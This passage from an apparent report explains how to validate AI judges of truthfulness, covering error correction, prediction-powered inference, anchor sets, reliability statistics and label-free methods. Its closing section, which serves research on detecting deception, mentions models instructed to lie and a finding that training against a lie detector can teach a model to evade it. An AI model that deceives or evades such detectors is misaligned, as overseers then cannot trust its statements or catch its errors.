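The correction does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the labels only to estimate error rates and discards their direct evidence of how many of the model's answers are true.

The third method, *prediction-powered inference*, keeps that information. Suppose 66 of the 100 labelled answers from A are true, and the judge passed 75 of those 100 but 78.5% of the other 400. The labelled answers were probably slightly worse than the rest, so the method raises the estimate from 66% to about 68%. The margin of error on the difference between A and B is still about 10 points, twice B's real lead. Four times as many labels and verdicts would halve that margin, but the developer would still fail to detect B's lead about half the time.

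Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that the correction rarely saves labels. They had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The correction would have needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even with unlimited free verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 gets most questions right, so a judge that passes nearly all of its answers can seem accurate without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

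The correction is most useful when the share of true answers differs between the labelled set and the set under test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this a genuine advantage, though its own method needed fewer labels. The correction could also reduce the number of labels needed if one set of error rates worked for several models, but Fiedler points out that checking this requires labels from each model. Prediction-powered inference isn't a complete remedy either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

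The best agency practice to borrow is therefore having people score a random sample, as Texas does for essays. Developers should also decide the sample's size in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every answer, up to 3,000 answers. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations, so someone who keeps adding labels until one model seems ahead will be wrong far more often than the interval implies. Ameur and colleagues also offer a wider interval that allows for repeated checks, which contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of simulations.

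### Anchor sets and new versions

Sunkavalli tested an agency-style anchor set on the 12 language models that marked Brazilian essays with very different severity. The method adds or subtracts a constant so that a model's average on the anchor essays matches the human average. Without anchors, the models' typical error on other essays was 191 points out of 1,000. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Thirty essays gave nearly all the improvement, but most of the error remained because a constant can't correct differences from the human scores that vary from essay to essay.

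The remaining error still affects pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, adjustment with 100 anchors cut the share of essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share that it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

Anchors, essays scored by both versions, were better at detecting a new version's change in severity. Twenty anchors were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100. Scoring each essay repeatedly made the scores more stable but no more accurate, because random differences between repeated scores made up only about 8% of the variation, while differences in severity and disagreements about particular essays made up 31%. Sunkavalli added the anchor tests after the preregistered study, so they need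 repeating on other essays.

A truthfulness judge would need a larger anchor set, because a verdict of true or false carries less information than a score out of 1,000. In the earlier example, one judge accepts 95% of true answers and 20% of false ones, and its replacement accepts 88% and 5%. On 10 true and 10 false anchors, only about two verdicts would change. Even if all the changes went in the same direction, it would take at least six to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. A set of 100 anchors, split the same way, would produce about 11. The developer should count changes on true and false answers separately, keep the anchors out of public datasets so that models can't learn them, and remove any whose facts have changed.

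### A minimum protocol and the identical-answer test

Norman and colleagues condensed their study of 21 judges into the five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. They wrote it mainly for judges that compare two answers, so some steps need adapting for a judge that evaluates one answer at a time.

| Step | Use for a judge of single answers |
|---|---|
| Report agreement corrected for chance, such as kappa | Applies directly |
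| Show each pair of answers in both orders | No equivalent, but the developer can vary other irrelevant features, such as hedging |
| Repeat the test at least three times, with stored responses turned off | Applies directly |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness | Two sets of factual questions would be more relevant |
| If repeated verdicts agree above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Check that a consistent judge isn't consistently swayed by an irrelevant feature |

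The last step is meant to catch judges such as Qwen 3 8B, which was highly consistent but whose preference for one position was 19 points away from an even split. But the protocol doesn't require the checks that matter most for models A and B, which are separate error rates for each model and an anchor set. A judge could therefore pass all five steps and still reverse a ranking or score differently after its provider updates it.

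Another simple check is to give a judge two identical answers and ask which is better. The correct verdict is a tie, so nobody has to label anything. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that its judges always passed. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, asked whether passing shows that a judge is useful. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness.

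Two judges compared 102 pairs of identical answers, with both neutral and strict instructions, and neither ever preferred one copy. They then compared each answer with a worse one of similar length. With neutral instructions, the judges chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. With strict instructions, these rates fell to 59% and 79%, even though both judges still passed the identical-answer test, which a judge could also pass by calling every pair a tie.

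Failing the test can also be misleading. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of ordinary identical answers a tie, but chose a winner in all 80 pairs of answers that were empty or contained only spaces. Its overall failure rate of 67% came entirely from input that a developer could filter out. For a judge of single answers, the nearest equivalent of this test is to submit the same answer under different model names and check that the verdict stays the same.

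### When reliability statistics describe the test

Some statistics from educational testing can mislead developers who apply them to judges. In September 2026, Zhu argued this about three statistics that are attractive because they need no human labels. Zhu had built the science answers that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked, so Zhu knew the correct verdicts. The table compares the judge with a perfect scorer when an answer needs five of the ten claims to pass.

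| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass or fail decisions that were right | 0.928 | 1.000 |

KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency, measures whether the ten claims rank the answers consistently. If *r* is the average correlation between claims, KR-20 is roughly 10*r*/(1 + 9*r*), which gives 0.52 for this test's value of 0.098. The formula does not separate the judge's mistakes from variation among the answers. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

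The *dependability index* is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it is low when many answers are close to that mark, however well the judge scores them. It is not the probability of a correct decision, although it runs from 0 to 1 and uses the pass mark. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list, and estimates how often a decision based on them would match one based on the whole list. That suits an examination whose questions change every year, but a developer who wants to know whether the judge applied these ten claims correctly needs a different measure.

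Two of the three statistics were higher for the faulty judge than for the perfect one. The exact figures depend on one judge and 180 answers, but the argument mostly rests on what the formulas measure, so it should hold for other judges. Zhu proposes calculating each statistic for the correct verdicts as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and rejects claims, both of which require labels. In this test, 5 of the 130 claims accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the error counts also showed which claims to rewrite.

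The agencies' PRMSE avoids the worst of these problems, since a perfect scorer always gets 1. It still rises when answers vary more in quality, so developers shouldn't use it to compare judges tested on different sets of answers.

### When people can't tell what is true

Correcting a judge's errors, checking each model separately and building an anchor set all require someone who can tell true answers from false ones. Testing agencies have no substitute for such a person, because they define the right score as the one trained markers would give. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels may no longer be a reliable standard, partly because people often disagree. That is a good reason to report disagreement, but on many factual questions better evidence can resolve the disagreement. Answers that no available expert can check are a harder problem.

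The safest response is to publish a range. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, usable labels cover 80% of a model's work, and the successes in that part make up 44.5% of the total. The overall success rate must therefore be between 44.5%, if everything else failed, and 64.5%, if everything else succeeded. Extrapolating from the easier cases gave 43.1%, below the possible range. Such a range is often too wide to rank two models, but it shows how much of a claimed difference depends on unchecked answers.

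They also analyse a way to estimate error rates with no labels, using three judges. If the judges make mistakes independently, how often they agree with one another reveals how accurate each one is. For any two judges, the covariance of their verdicts is

covariance = θ(1 − θ) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

where *J* is a judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Three judges give three such equations, and a fourth equation based on all three verdicts makes it possible to solve for θ and the three values of *J*. But if all three judges learned the same misconception, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. In a simulation, its average error grew from about 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more closely related, while the error from checking a random 10% by hand stayed below 1 point. The three verdicts can't show how related the mistakes are, so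 the method needs outside evidence exactly where people can't provide it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives good reason to expect shared mistakes, especially among models from one company.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes having the models under test write questions for one another and criticise the answers. A statistical model then ranks the tested models by the results. This could work well where a critic can produce something easy to check. For example, a person who can't factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors. Many claims in history or medicine can't be checked so quickly, and a persuasive critic could win the argument while being wrong. A ranking also doesn't show what share of a model's answers are true.

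People can at least spend their time where they are most likely to help. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight people with 17 small language models that rated 1,600 summaries of news articles. They counted a rating as hard if the scores for it varied unusually far from what a statistical model predicted. For consistency with the article, the quality closest to truthfulness, 75% of the ratings were hard for the models and 51% for the people. Features of the texts partly predicted which cases were hard only for the models, so a developer could send those to people first. This wouldn't help with questions that people also find hard.

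### Looking for evidence of belief

A testing agency never has to find out whether a student believes what she writes, so its procedures don't help with judging honesty. An anchor set for an honesty judge would need labels for whether each statement's author believed it, and people can't determine that by checking facts.

One possible substitute is the confidence a model reports. Choi and colleagues found that it was informative but often far too high. On a benchmark of questions with images, the gap between average confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 points. They used confidence only to sort answers into groups before people checked a random sample from each, which works even if the confidence is exaggerated. Reported confidence is much weaker as evidence of belief, because a model that misstates a fact can misstate its confidence too.

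Detectors that read a model's activations don't depend on what the model reports, but they still need labels to learn from. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), researchers trained detectors of false answers on labels from GPT-5-mini. On 1,853 TruthfulQA answers, that judge accepted only 0.46% of the false answers but rejected 8.5% of the true ones, often because they were hedged or incomplete. These figures exclude 147 answers on which the judge's verdict changed, so its usual error rate may be higher. The researchers recognised that a detector could learn the judge's quirks instead of factual error. Even with perfect labels, it would learn to find false statements, including those a model makes in good faith.

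Developers could build a partial anchor set by choosing facts that a model reliably gets right and instructing it to lie about them, so that they know which statements contradict the information the model had. But lies told on instruction may leave different traces from deception learned in training, so a detector could catch the first and miss the second. Its accuracy could also change once developers use it as a reward, since Cundy and Gleave found that training against a lie detector can teach a model to evade it. They would then need new anchors from the trained model, whose answers to the old instruction to lie might no longer resemble the deception they wanted to detect.
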